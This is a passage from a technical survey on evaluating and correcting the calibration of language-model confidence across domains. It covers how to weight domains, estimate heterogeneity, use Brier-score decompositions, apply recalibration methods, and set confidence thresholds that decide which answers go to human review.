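| | DSC | 0.049 | 0.049 | 0.086 |
| Genetic variants | Brier score | 0.351 | 0.299 | 0.154 |
| | MCB | 0.116 | 0.055 | 0.011 |
| | DSC | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.105 |

Most of the improvement in calibration carried over to the new domain (86% for drug effects, 64% for gene dependency and 58% for genetic variants), but almost none of the improvement in discrimination (DSC) did. On genetic variants, DSC was lower than before training. Brier scores improved a lot in all three tests, but the classifier beat a constant forecast of 50% only on gene dependency. Someone who looked only at the Brier scores could easily conclude that the model had learned to judge evidence in the new field.

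Even the calibration result may depend on how the researchers built the benchmark. All three domains have a base rate of 50%, so a classifier that learns to keep its average probability near 50% will be better calibrated in the third domain too. Igoe and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain the transfer. Testing the classifier on a domain where 10% of hypotheses are supported would show whether anything more general transferred. The remaining miscalibration was also large, equivalent to a constant gap of 15 points for drug effects, 19 for gene dependency and 23 for genetic variants.

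The failure to transfer discrimination is easier to explain, at least for genetic variants. Without any evidence, the classifier trained on all three domains gave the correct outcome an average probability of 73%, and providing up to 16 results raised this by only 5 percentage points. Much of its discrimination therefore came from patterns it had learned about particular variants and traits. For example, variants that people tend to inherit together have similar associations, so a known result for one helps predict the result for another. A classifier trained only on cancer cells cannot learn these patterns.

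## How the weight given to each domain changes the verdict

Suppose a model assigns 80% confidence to every answer in a test with 900 history questions, 80 law questions and 20 medical questions. It gets 80% right in history, 65% in law and 55% in medicine, so it is calibrated in history but overconfident by 15 percentage points in law and 25 in medicine. The weight given to each domain in the average determines how well calibrated the model looks overall.

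### Seven sets of weights

For simplicity, let the sampling variance of each domain's overconfidence be 0.16 divided by its number of questions. Seven ways of weighting the domains give these averages:

| Weights | History | Law | Medicine | Average overconfidence | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of test questions | 90% | 8% | 2% | 0.017 | ±0.025 |
| Precision (inverse variance) | 90% | 8% | 2% | 0.017 | ±0.025 |
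| Random effects | 40% | 35% | 25% | 0.116 | ±0.144 |
| Equal | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.133 | ±0.066 |
| Expected use | 10% | 60% | 30% | 0.165 | ±0.074 |
| Expected use × cost of error | 5% | 27% | 68% | 0.211 | ±0.122 |
| Worst domain only | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.250 | ±0.175 |

A second model that is overconfident by 5 points in every domain looks worse than the first model under the first two sets of weights and better under the other five.

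Weighting each domain by its share of the questions gives the expected score on a random question from the test. These weights are the default because pooling all the answers applies them automatically, but they depend on how many questions the test's makers collected in each domain. Cacioli had 3,610 MMLU questions to draw on for the applied group and 987 for the humanities, and these counts are a poor guide to how often people ask about either.

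Precision weights are proportional to one over the sampling variance of each domain's estimate. They give the least noisy average if every domain has the same true overconfidence. Here they match each domain's share of the questions only because every question has the same variance.

Random-effects weights suit someone who treats these domains as a sample and wants the average over all such domains. Equal weights make each listed domain equally important, so the result depends on the list. For example, splitting law into contract law and criminal law would double law's weight relative to each other domain.

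Expected use is the right basis for weighting domains in a particular deployment. A firm whose staff ask about history 10% of the time, law 60% and medicine 30% would see 16.5 more errors per 100 answers than the model's confidence implies. If an unexpected error in medicine is also five times as harmful as one elsewhere, multiplying each use share by its relative harm and rescaling gives the next row of the table.

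The worst domain matters when every domain must meet a minimum standard. *Calibration-Constrained Diagnostics for Evaluating LLM Self-Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of two equally weighted categories with calibration errors of 0 and 0.14. Their average of 0.07 is within a tolerance of 0.10, but the second category's error exceeds it. The paper proposes a measure that counts only the categories within the tolerance.

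Such a rule needs enough questions in each domain. A perfectly calibrated domain with 20 questions would show a gap of more than 10 points about 26% of the time. With ten such domains, at least one would fail in about 95% of tests, and the one that looked most overconfident would appear to be off by about 14 points on average.

### How much the domains really differ

Heterogeneity is the variation in true overconfidence between domains, as opposed to the variation that chance produces in the estimates. Its variance is called τ² (tau-squared). To estimate it, let y be a domain's measured overconfidence, v its sampling variance, w = 1/v its precision weight, and ȳ the precision-weighted mean. Then compute

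Q = sum of w(y − ȳ)².

If k domains all had the same true value, Q would average k − 1. Here k − 1 is 2 and Q is 17.3. The share of the observed variation that goes beyond chance is

I² = (Q − (k − 1))/Q = 88%.

A common estimate of the variance itself is

τ² = (Q − (k − 1))/(Σw − Σw²/Σw) = 0.0133,

so true overconfidence varies between domains with a standard deviation, τ, of about 11.5 points. Random-effects weights are 1/(v + τ²). History's sampling variance is tiny compared with τ², and so is its advantage from having 900 questions, which is why its weight falls from 90% to 40%.

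τ measures the size of the differences between domains in percentage points, so it is more useful than I² for deciding whether one figure can serve all domains. I² is easy to misread as the size of the differences, but it also depends on the number of questions. If each domain had ten times as many questions and the same results, I² would rise to 99%, while τ would stay at about 12 points.

The random-effects mean overconfidence is 0.116, with a 95% interval from −0.03 to 0.26. This interval covers the average over many domains. Overconfidence also varies between domains with standard deviation τ, so the range for one new domain is wider. Adding τ² to the variance of the mean gives a range from −0.15 to 0.38. Testing more domains would narrow the first interval toward zero width, but if τ is 11.5 points, the range for a new domain would never be narrower than about ±23 points.

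Even that range is too narrow, because three domains are far too few to estimate τ. The usual correction replaces the multiplier of 1.96 with 12.7, which makes the range wider than the full span of possible values. The calculation also assumes that the new domain resembles the tested ones, but evaluators rarely choose domains at random.

Heterogeneity can also be close to zero. *Zuse* (Imam, 2026) tested a family of models, sold by Imam's company, that choose among supplied options instead of writing text. On the same reading and topic questions in 26 languages, the largest model's overconfidence had a standard deviation of 1.5 points between languages. Chance alone would produce about 1.4, so τ is about half a point and I² about 13%. But across the 11 sources of questions in the wider test, the same model ranged from 7 points underconfident to 9 points overconfident. One calibration figure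 could serve all 26 languages on the reading and topic questions, but not all 11 sources.

### Partial pooling

The same model of variation can improve the estimates for individual domains through partial pooling, which replaces each domain's result with a weighted average of that result and the random-effects mean. The domain's own result gets a weight of τ²/(τ² + v). In the example, medicine falls from 0.25 to 0.20 because it has only 20 questions, while law changes from 0.15 to 0.146 and history stays at 0.00.

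Partial pooling reduces error on average when there are many small domains, such as the 57 subjects of MMLU. It also keeps the ranking of domains from being mostly due to chance. But it assumes there is no prior reason to expect medicine to differ from the other domains. If there is reason to expect worse results in medicine, partial pooling will make the model look safer than it is. An analyst can instead shrink the estimate toward a value predicted from the domain's accuracy, since accuracy predicts overconfidence well for some models. A reviewer deciding whether to allow medical use should also see the unpooled estimate and its interval.

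### Averaging the terms or reweighting the questions

"Equal weight per domain" can mean two calculations. An analyst can compute MCB in each domain and average the results, or weight the questions so that each domain counts equally and compute MCB once for the whole set. The Brier score is the same either way, but its decomposition terms differ by the hidden miscalibration H and the between-domain spread V from the pooling identities, both computed with the new weights.

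In the example, MCB is 0 in history, 0.0225 in law and 0.0625 in medicine:

| Weights | MCB of the reweighted pool | Average of the domains' MCBs |
|---|---|---|
| Share of test questions | 0.0003 | 0.0031 |
| Equal | 0.018 | 0.028 |
| Expected use | 0.027 | 0.032 |

The largest of these figures is about a hundred times the smallest, though all six come from the same answers. The reweighted pool is the relevant figure for someone who receives a mixture of questions and sees only the model's confidence, while the average is more relevant to people who each work in one domain.

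Equal weights also magnify the noise that makes small domains look miscalibrated. With ten bins per domain, a perfectly calibrated model would have an expected average MCB of 0.005 if domains were weighted by their share of questions and 0.034 if they were weighted equally, mostly because of the 20 medical questions. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark for models that moderate online content, uses pooled ECE as its main measure for this reason. A bias-corrected MCB avoids most of the problem while keeping equal weights.

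Equal weights don't give domains equal influence on an average of raw Brier scores. *PredictaBoard* (2025) points out that the scale of the score depends on the base rate. Domains with a high uncertainty term (UNC) therefore usually dominate the average.

### Pooled and averaged results in published studies

Imam's largest model had a pooled ECE of 0.016 on 20,044 questions. Calculating ECE separately for each of the 11 sources, then weighting each source by its number of questions, gave an average of 0.035. Both figures give the sources the same weights, so the difference comes from pooling, which lets overconfidence on knowledge questions offset underconfidence on grammar questions. ECEs for individual sources ranged from 0.007 to 0.091.

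The mean ECE was 0.100 on another collection of 14 datasets, but these averaged only about 140 questions each. Noise alone could produce an ECE of around 0.08 at that size, so this figure isn't good evidence that the model is worse calibrated there.

In *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) tested ten open models, varying the language of the question, the answer and the request for confidence. One set of questions concerned particular cultures. When the question and answer shared a language other than the relevant culture's own, pooling the language combinations gave an AUROC of 0.823 and an ECE of 0.285, while averaging their separate scores gave 0.805 and 0.293. Pooling made both measures look better, and it raised the AUROC advantage over asking and answering in the culture's own language from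 0.008 to 0.026.

When domains have the same number of questions, weighting them equally or by their share of questions makes practically no difference to accuracy and mean confidence. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* argues for equal weights, but each of its six domains has 2,000 questions, so the choice matters only for measures such as AUROC, where pooling would also compare answers from different domains.

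Equal weights can also be hard to notice. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 was overconfident by 10 points at the confidence value it used most. That figure is the equally weighted mean of 6, 10 and 14 points on three datasets, so someone whose questions resemble the third dataset should expect 14 points of overconfidence, 40% more than the reported mean.

Missing results can also change the weights. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, stated confidence was available for 1,166 test questions from 12 combinations of model and dataset, while agreement between answers was available for 2,451 questions from 29 combinations. Their pooled ECEs would have reflected different mixtures of models and datasets, so the researchers also used the 842 questions that had every measure.

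### When precision depends on the result

Precision weights can mislead even if random effects are small, because the estimated variance often depends on the quantity being measured. The variance of a domain's accuracy a over n questions is a(1 − a)/n, so a question in a domain with 95% accuracy counts about five times as much as one in a domain with 60%. If the model gets every answer in a domain right and always states the same confidence, the estimated variance is zero and that domain gets all the weight, even if it has only 20 questions.

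Models tend to be less overconfident where they are more accurate, so these weights usually make the average too favorable. In the three-domain example, using the actual variances per question (0.16, 0.23 and 0.25) lowers the precision-weighted overconfidence from 0.017 to 0.012. The problem is worse for MCB because a squared gap has a small sampling variance when the gap is small, so domains that happen to look calibrated get the most weight.

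Cacioli's study of 33 models shows how large the effect can be. As a robustness check, it averaged the models' AUROCs within each group of subjects using inverse-variance weights. The weights apply to models, not domains, but the difficulty is the same:

| Group of subjects | Unweighted mean | Inverse-variance mean |
|---|---|---|
| Applied and professional | 0.750 | 0.711 |
| Formal reasoning | 0.655 | 0.572 |
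| Natural science | 0.662 | 0.534 |

All three means fall, and natural science replaces formal reasoning in last place. This is partly because weak models make many errors, which narrows their intervals, so they get more weight and pull the averages toward 0.5. Gemma 3 1B, the least accurate model in the study, has an AUROC of about 0.50 in all three groups. Weights based on the published intervals reproduce the three reported means, and with them this model gets about 16% of the total in the applied group, 34% in formal reasoning and 22% in natural science.

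The number of errors only partly explains why Gemma 3 1B's AUROC intervals are so narrow. In formal reasoning, the model got 65 questions right and 185 wrong. If its confidences had all been different and unrelated to correctness, the interval would have been about 0.16 wide. The actual width was 0.05, which suggests the model gave most answers the same confidence. Ties keep AUROC near 0.5 in every resample, so a confidence measure that contains almost no information appears very precise.

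The change in last place comes from a much stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Because its seven errors in natural science were apparently tied, its AUROC there has an interval 0.028 wide, and that result gets about 48% of the weight for natural science. Without it, the natural science mean is about 0.58, slightly above formal reasoning, and weighting no longer changes the order. Removing Gemma 3 1B as well gives means of about 0.75 for the applied group, 0.61 for formal reasoning and 0.64 for natural science, which are much closer to the unweighted means.

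Random-effects weights would have prevented most of this. The variation between models in natural science implies a τ of about 0.06, which would limit Gemini 2.5 Pro's share of the weight to about 5% and give a mean of about 0.65. The inverse-variance result therefore isn't evidence that models discriminate worse in natural science than in formal reasoning. The applied group ranks first in every version of the calculation.

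### Balanced Brier scores

Some researchers reweight right and wrong answers instead of domains. Fonseca, Prenassi and colleagues (2026), in *When High Accuracy Hides Poor Calibration*, trained language models to classify texts and compared them with logistic regression, which they consider well calibrated. They argue that correct answers dominate an accurate model's Brier score and ECE and hide severe overconfidence in its errors. Both measures sometimes made the language models look better calibrated than logistic regression. Their Balanced Brier Score, which balances the contributions of right and wrong answers within each confidence bin, makes the language models look substantially worse. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) describes a precedent, the stratified Brier score of Wallace and colleagues.

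Suppose a model gives 98% confidence to each of 100 answers and gets 95 right. Its Brier score is 0.048, which looks excellent, but its confidence is useless for finding the five errors because it is the same for every answer. A balanced score, which gives the right and wrong answers half the weight each, is 0.480.

The model's main failure is a lack of discrimination, since its DSC is zero. Its miscalibration is small, with an MCB of 0.0009, because its 98% confidence is close to its 95% accuracy. Its UNC is 0.0475, which gives a skill of −2%, so its confidence is no better than a constant. Splitting the ordinary Brier score into these components or dividing it by UNC is enough to reveal the problem, so the score does not need new weights.

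Balancing also stops the score from being proper. If right answers have weight r and wrong answers weight s, the expected penalty for stating p when the true probability is q is

rq(1 − p)² + s(1 − q)p²,

which is lowest at p = rq/(rq + s(1 − q)). At 95% accuracy, the simple balanced score gives each wrong answer 19 times the weight of a right one. An answer with a 95% chance of being right then gets its best expected score at a stated confidence of 50%. A model that always says 50% has a balanced score of 0.25, and one that always says 95%, which is perfectly calibrated, has 0.45. Complete balance within each bin would have the same effect. Any bin containing both kinds of answer would have a penalty of half of (1 − p)² plus half of p², whatever its accuracy, and this is lowest at 50%.

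Unlike weights that depend on the outcome, domain weights don't change which confidence has the lowest expected penalty. A question's domain is known before anyone marks the answer, so the true probability is still the best confidence to report within each domain.

The same problem arises in training. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (2026) examined models that classify patients' clinical conditions. Their Brier scores were much worse on patients who had a condition than on those who didn't. Giving the positive cases more weight in training improved the Brier score for those cases but worsened it for the negative cases and overall. Even a calibrated model can score differently on the two classes, so the gap alone doesn't prove miscalibration. If a condition affects 10% of patients and a model correctly gives each a 10% chance, its Brier score is 0.81 on those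 who have it and 0.01 on the others.

Splitting by the true class still helps show what kind of mistake a model makes. In *Safety-Flag*, Llama-3.1-8B had an ECE of 0.030 on harmful items and 0.730 on benign ones, because it flags too much. But a moderator who sees a flag doesn't know the item's true class, so neither figure shows how far to trust the model's confidence in that flag.

*When Calibration Rankings Reverse* also reweights by outcome, but to compare models with different accuracies. Yang, Zhang and colleagues note that if two models state 100% confidence on every answer, the more accurate one gets the better ECE despite their identical confidence. To compare a model with accuracy A to a weaker one with accuracy B, they multiply the weight of the stronger model's right answers by B/A and of its wrong answers by (1 − B)/(1 − A), which gives both models the same weighted accuracy.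 In comparisons of small and large models, this and two related adjustments reversed the original ranking in up to 53% of cases, depending on the setting.

The original ranking may still be correct even if reweighting reverses it. Suppose one model gets 90% of answers right and always states 90% confidence, and another gets 60% right and always states 60%. Both are perfectly calibrated. Reweighting the first model's answers to 60% accuracy leaves its confidence at 90%, so it now appears overconfident by 30 points and ranks below the second on calibration. The adjustment helps show whether a model gives lower confidence to its errors, but AUROC measures that more directly. A user wants to know how many errors to expect at a stated confidence, and the unadjusted figures are correct for that purpose.

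### Should anyone report a single number?

Someone choosing between two models has to rank them, and an average with explicit weights makes the basis of that ranking visible. Readers who get only a table of domain results will form their own average anyway, probably without thinking about the weights. Averages are also less noisy than results for small domains. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* shows that the ordinary and balanced error rates are both special cases of expected cost, so choosing between them implicitly means choosing costs. Similarly, weighting domains by use and cost turns the average into an estimate of the expected cost of errors for a particular user.

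If models are ranked by a single number, it should be a proper score, such as the Brier score. *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* (2024) argues that calibration metrics can help developers diagnose a system but are not useful for assessing its performance. For example, ranking models by miscalibration (MCB) would reward a model that always states its overall accuracy as its confidence.

A law firm and a hospital need to weight domains differently, but a developer who publishes a single average chooses one set of weights for both. An average can also favor a model that is worse at the task. In *Safety-Flag*, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest pooled ECE of the ranked models, 0.127 against 0.368 for Llama-3.1-8B, but it missed the largest share of harmful items.

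The case against averaging across domains is stronger for calibration, because errors in different domains can also cancel out. If a developer publishes the decomposition terms and question counts for each domain, a hospital can apply its own weights, which it couldn't do with the average alone. A single proper score is defensible for an overall ranking if the evaluator states the weights and checks whether other plausible weights would change the order.

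The evaluator can also report the weights at which the models' order changes. In the example, the other model is overconfident by 5 points in every domain. The first model has lower average overconfidence only if 0.15 times the weight of law plus 0.25 times the weight of medicine is below 0.05. This means law must have less than a third of the weight if there are no medical questions, and medicine less than a fifth if there are no legal ones. A firm that knows only roughly what its staff ask about can use these limits to tell which model to prefer.

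## What the diagnosis implies for correction and deployment

If a model is 15 points overconfident on legal questions, a firm using it can lower the model's confidence figures. But if the model gives right and wrong legal answers the same confidence, lowering the figures won't help anyone find the mistakes. The firm then needs a different source of confidence, or a person to check the answers.

### Relabelling the confidence

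There are three common ways to recalibrate confidence, all of which use answers that someone has already marked.

Temperature scaling divides the log-odds of the confidence, ln(p/(1 − p)), by one fitted positive number. If that number is 2, 99% becomes 91% and 80% becomes 67%. Confidences above 50% stay above 50%, so this method can't fully correct a model that gives 95% confidence to answers that are right 30% of the time. Platt scaling multiplies the log-odds by one fitted number and adds another, so it can also shift all the confidences up or down. Isotonic regression fits the non-decreasing curve used in CORP.

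Temperature and Platt scaling normally preserve the order of the confidences without merging distinct values, so they leave DSC and AUROC unchanged, and MCB is the only part of the score they can improve. Isotonic regression merges some neighbouring values, which can lower AUROC by creating ties or raise it where accuracy fell as confidence rose.

Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Pinocchio*, compared relabelling with a new source of confidence. Pinocchio is a separate model that reads a question and another model's answer and estimates the probability that the answer is right. The researchers trained it on 32,419 marked answers from seven models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. The results on 1,953 test answers were:

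| Confidence measure | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.610 | 0.299 | 0.326 |
| Stated confidence after Platt scaling | 0.610 | 0.034 | 0.232 |
| Pinocchio | 0.863 | 0.107 | 0.164 |

About 53% of the answers were right, so a constant forecast of 53% would have a Brier score of 0.249. Platt scaling removed most of the calibration error, but the recalibrated confidence still has a skill of only about 7% relative to that constant forecast. Pinocchio's skill is 34%, although its ECE is three times that of the recalibrated confidence. Pinocchio receives the benchmark's name, so some of its AUROC comes from pooling 20 benchmarks. Without the benchmark and model names, its AUROC was 0.813.

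A temperature can improve discrimination if it is applied before the model generates its answers. Lamb and colleagues fitted a temperature to the token probabilities, sampled ten answers to each question, and measured how much the answers varied in meaning. Changing the temperature changes the samples, so their variation can contain new information. On a reading test, this raised the AUROC for Qwen2.5 7B from 0.590 to 0.707. The graded answers were the same in both cases.

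### One correction for each domain

Model A, from the section on pooling, gives 80% confidence to every answer but gets 60% right in mathematics and 100% in history. A single correction for both subjects leaves its confidence at 80%, but separate corrections change it to 60% in mathematics and 100% in history, the same as Model B. The pooled AUROC then rises from 0.5 to 0.81, even though the ranking of answers within each subject is unchanged.

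Perfect correction in every domain reduces H, the hidden miscalibration, to zero. The average within-domain DSC and the between-domain spread V stay the same, so by the pooling identities the pooled DSC rises by exactly the original H. The Brier score improves by the sum of the original pooled MCB and the original H.

A correction from one domain can worsen calibration in another. Applying Model A's mathematics correction to history lowers its confidence there from 80% to 60%, although every answer is right. The gap between confidence and accuracy doubles to 40 points, and MCB rises from 0.04 to 0.16.

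A correction fitted on one dataset works on another when the errors have the same direction. In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) applied Platt corrections across three datasets: a reading test, MMLU, and TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions. Their system rewords each answer with phrases such as "probably" to match the corrected confidence, and other models judge how confident the wording sounds. When the confidence came from repeated sampling, a correction fitted on TruthfulQA reduced the calibration error on MMLU by 62%, compared with 50% for a correction fitted on MMLU itself. Yeh and colleagues explain that a correction has little to learn from in a domain with weak miscalibration, so one fitted on a domain with a stronger bias in the same direction can do better.

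### When the domain is new

About a hundred marked answers can be enough to recalibrate in a new domain. When Hayes and colleagues left whole domains out of Pinocchio's training, its ECE on them was 0.271. Platt scaling with about 100 marked answers from the new domain reduced this to 0.050, and isotonic regression to 0.080. AUROC was also lower than on familiar domains, and recalibration did not restore it. The researchers advise recalibrating if the ranking of answers still holds in the new setting, and fine-tuning if the ranking has deteriorated too. In the biology experiments described earlier, training on other domains likewise improved calibration in a new one but hardly changed DSC.

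Fine-tuning a model for better calibration may also help less outside its training domains. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025), fine-tuning reduced the ECE of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 0.195 to 0.024 on the datasets used for training, while temperature scaling reduced it only to 0.113. On a separate science test, both methods had nearly the same ECE, at 0.069 and 0.068.

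*Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) reports a much worse failure in a probe that predicts whether a model has seen enough of a video to answer a question. On a new benchmark, the probe's ECE was 0.808. Its accuracy was 14% with the old threshold and 87% with a threshold chosen for that benchmark. These figures add up to about 100%, as they would if the old threshold put almost every case in one class and the new one put almost every case in the other. The new threshold may therefore reflect little more than the new base rate.

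In the same paper, recalibration slightly reduced accuracy where the base rate had not changed. A developer who doesn't know the new base rate can't tell in advance whether a correction will help.

### Inferring the domain from unmarked questions

In 2024, Li and colleagues proposed a recalibrator for users whose subject is unknown. It takes 20 of the user's questions, without marked answers, and predicts a precision curve, which gives the fraction of answers above each confidence threshold that are right. An operator who wants 90% precision looks up the lowest threshold predicted to reach it.

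To train the recalibrator, the researchers built 20,000 artificial mixtures of marked questions, such as 80% biology and 20% history, and computed the true precision curve for each. They then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama model to predict the curve at ten thresholds from a sample of 20 questions. They penalized overestimates of precision five times as heavily as underestimates, because an overestimate lets through more errors than the operator expects.

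They tested it on 2,000 new mixtures of MMLU subjects, answered by Google's PaLM2-Large, with a target of 90% precision:

| Source of the precision curve | Mixtures that reached 90% | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all questions | 64% | 88% |
| Average over domains | 78% | 84% |
| 20 marked answers from the mixture | 47% | 86% |
| Recalibrator (20 unmarked questions) | 85% | 80% |
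| True curve | 100% | 85% |

Twenty marked answers are too few to estimate a curve directly, but the questions alone are enough to recognize the subject. The recalibrator succeeds partly because it is conservative, accepting fewer right answers than any other method in the table. Its success rate fell to 68% when overestimates and underestimates were penalized equally. On another dataset, where the test domains were absent from training, it reached the target in 74% of mixtures, compared with 63% for either average.

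Later methods also try to avoid marking answers in the new domain. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's local correction adjusts each confidence using similar questions that already have marked answers. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) uses a second, approximately calibrated model as the reference. *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026) adjusts small models as they answer a stream of 2,000 unmarked questions that moves through four domains. It is still worth marking some answers in the new domain, because unmarked questions can't show whether such a correction has worked. A reference model, for example, may be miscalibrated there.

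### A gate for automatic answers

A gate acts automatically on answers whose confidence reaches a threshold and sends the rest to people. Suppose checking an answer costs c, an unchecked error costs L, and the answer is correct with probability p. Acting without a check is cheaper when (1 − p)L < c, or p > 1 − c/L. If an error costs 20 times as much as a check, the threshold is 95%.

This rule needs calibrated confidence. An operator can instead grade a sample of answers and choose the lowest confidence threshold at which the accepted answers reach a target accuracy. This method uses only the order of the confidences, so a badly calibrated measure can still work well for deciding which answers to accept.

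Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, tested gates of the second kind. A small open model, Gemma 2 2B, answered 10,705 questions and got 81% right. The researchers compared several confidence measures, including a trained head, which is a linear probe on the model's final layer:

| Confidence measure | ECE | MCB | DSC | Automated at 90% accuracy | Automated at 95% | Automated at 97% |
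|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated with the answer | 0.07 | 0.006 | 0.012 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Same model as judge | 0.07 | 0.018 | 0.029 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Token probability | 0.11 | 0.029 | 0.051 | 71.8% | 15.4% | 8.4% |
| Trained head | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.064 | 85.5% | 62.1% | 38.2% |

Anyone who chose by ECE would reject the trained head and could pick stated confidence, which could not be used to automate any answers. It took only eight distinct values and stayed close to the overall accuracy, so no threshold could select a group of answers that was 90% right.

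The head's poor calibration comes partly from its training, which gave each right answer about a third as much weight as each wrong one. This divides the learned odds by about three, so an answer with a 90% chance of being right gets a confidence of about 75%. Platt scaling reduced the head's MCB to 0.0001 and left its AUROC at 0.88. The head's Brier score improved from 0.16 to 0.09, compared with 0.15 for recalibrated stated confidence.

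DSC doesn't fully determine how useful a gate is. Token probability has 80% of the head's DSC, but gating on it automates only a quarter as many answers at the 95% target, because the result at a strict target depends on the highest-confidence answers. An operator should therefore measure the share of answers automated at the target they will use.

An accuracy target of 95% is also more lenient than a 95% threshold from the cost rule, because the target only has to hold on average over all accepted answers. For the trained head, lowering the target from 97% to 95% admits another 24% of the answers, and only about 92% of those are right. If an error costs 20 times as much as a check, checking these additional answers still costs less on average than accepting them unchecked.

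These results come from a narrow test, with 98.5% of the test answers drawn from SQuAD, where the answer appears in a supplied passage. The other 164 came from TruthfulQA, where the model has to rely on what it has learned. On those, the head had an AUROC of 0.62 (interval 0.53 to 0.70) and the judge had 0.66 (0.58 to 0.73), so there is no evidence that the head is better for such questions. The judge was the same 2-billion-parameter model, and a larger judge might do much better. Both researchers work for Egen AI, the consulting company that funded the study.

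### One threshold for several domains

Suppose an operator automates only those Model A answers that meet a 75% confidence threshold. Every answer passes because the model always gives 80% confidence. In the mixed test, 20% of the automated answers are wrong, which looks acceptable, but 40% are wrong in mathematics and none in history. If mathematics makes up 90% of actual use, the error rate is 36%.

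Correcting confidence separately for each subject fixes the gate. History answers now have 100% confidence and pass without errors, while mathematics answers have 60% and all go to people for checking. To automate any of the mathematics answers, the operator needs a measure that separates more reliable answers from less reliable ones within the subject. For example, if a measure correctly gave 90% to half of the mathematics answers and 30% to the rest, the first half would pass with a 10% error rate.

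Alves and Vermeersch show how much a fixed threshold can vary in practice. They applied the trained head to six other datasets without retraining it, and kept the threshold at 0.5. The last column is calculated from their published precision and recall:

| Dataset | Model's accuracy | AUROC | Accuracy of automated answers | Share automated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RelationExtraction (facts in short passages) | 82% | 0.90 | 94% | 82% |
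| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 73% | 0.78 | 85% | 64% |
| TextbookQA (school science) | 62% | 0.82 | 89% | 15% |
| DuoRC (film plots) | 60% | 0.82 | 86% | 35% |
| RACE (school reading exams) | 50% | 0.82 | about 80% | about 30% |
| DROP (reading with arithmetic) | 50% | 0.76 | 75% | 32% |

The same threshold gave 95% accuracy on the original test, but an operator who expected 5% errors would get 25% on DROP. On TextbookQA the accepted answers are more accurate, but people would have to check about 85% of the answers.

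The ranking transferred to the new answers better than the threshold did, with a mean AUROC of 0.82 compared with 0.88 on the original test. When the researchers chose a new threshold using those same answers, the head automated 20.7% of them at the 95% target, and no other method automated more than 0.4%. All six datasets supply a passage, so they don't test the head on questions the model must answer from memory either.

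Conformal methods choose a threshold with a statistical guarantee on the error rate. The usual guarantee holds on average over a mixture of subjects, and it assumes that future questions resemble the marked questions used to set the threshold. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) handles unknown domains by using the similarity between new and marked questions.

A simpler safeguard is to check the gate in each domain. If 59 accepted answers contain no errors, the operator can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 5%. If the gate accepts 20.7% of answers, the operator needs to mark about 285 per domain to include 59 accepted ones, unless they filter the answers first. After launch, people see only the answers that the gate rejects, so they miss any wrong answers it accepts. Alves and Vermeersch therefore recommend that people also review a fraction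 of the high-confidence answers.

### Evidence from medicine

Medical tests show that the two failures can occur separately. Testoni and Calixto (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, tested ten open models on 1,810 questions from 11 specialties. Their main confidence measure was based on how much ten sampled answers agreed. These are the overall results for four models at a higher sampling temperature, with skill calculated from the published accuracy and Brier score:

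| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Brier skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 77% | 0.898 | 0.119 | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 42% | 0.868 | 0.101 | 37% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 77% | 0.858 | 0.036 | 36% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 60% | 0.708 | 0.040 | 6% |

Recalibration should help the first two models, whose confidence already separates right answers from wrong ones. It can do little for Mixtral, which has a low ECE but weak discrimination.

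The pattern also varied by specialty in the main experiment. In obstetrics and gynecology, Llama 3.2 3B got only 51% of the questions right but had the best AUROC. In pediatrics, DeepSeek-R1 was more accurate than Llama 3.1 70B (89% against 85%) but worse calibrated. Three OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and two smaller ones, were accurate and well calibrated but had surprisingly poor discrimination. A hospital using one of them would need a different confidence measure to select answers for review. The six common specialties had only 145 questions each, so many of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

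Details about the patient can matter as well as the specialty. *Calibrated?* (2026) added irrelevant mentions of a patient's sexual orientation or religion to medical questions. AUROC fell by up to 3.7 points for OpenBioLLM-70B, a biomedical model, but rose for GPT-5.1. Calibration often worsened, especially when the added detail was that the patient was homosexual. A threshold set on questions without such details may therefore perform differently for some patients.

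The review *Large language models in healthcare* found that only a minority of medical studies report calibration. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* found better Brier scores for token probability than for stated confidence in every model it tested, though GPT-4o's score improved only from 0.10 to 0.09. These scores don't show whether the gain came from calibration or discrimination.

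### Choosing a response

An analyst should first check whether the domain has enough right and wrong answers to estimate the terms. In the table, "high" MCB means MCB clearly above the value expected by chance, and "high" or "low" DSC refers to DSC as a share of UNC.

| Pattern | Response |
|---|---|
| Too few right or wrong answers to estimate the terms | Gather more marked answers, and have people review the model's answers until then. |
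| Low MCB, high DSC | Use the confidence as it is. Set the threshold from the costs and keep checking a sample of accepted answers. |
| High MCB, high DSC | Recalibrate with marked answers from the domain. |
| Low pooled MCB, high H | Recalibrate each domain separately, or use a method that infers the domain. |
| Low MCB, low DSC | Change the readout, for example to token probabilities, repeated sampling or a trained probe. If the model's accuracy already meets the target, automate the whole domain and check a sample. |
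| High MCB, low DSC | Change the readout first, then recalibrate the new one. Don't show users the old numbers. |
| Low DSC with every readout tried, and accuracy below the target | Have the model abstain in this domain, or send all its answers to people. |
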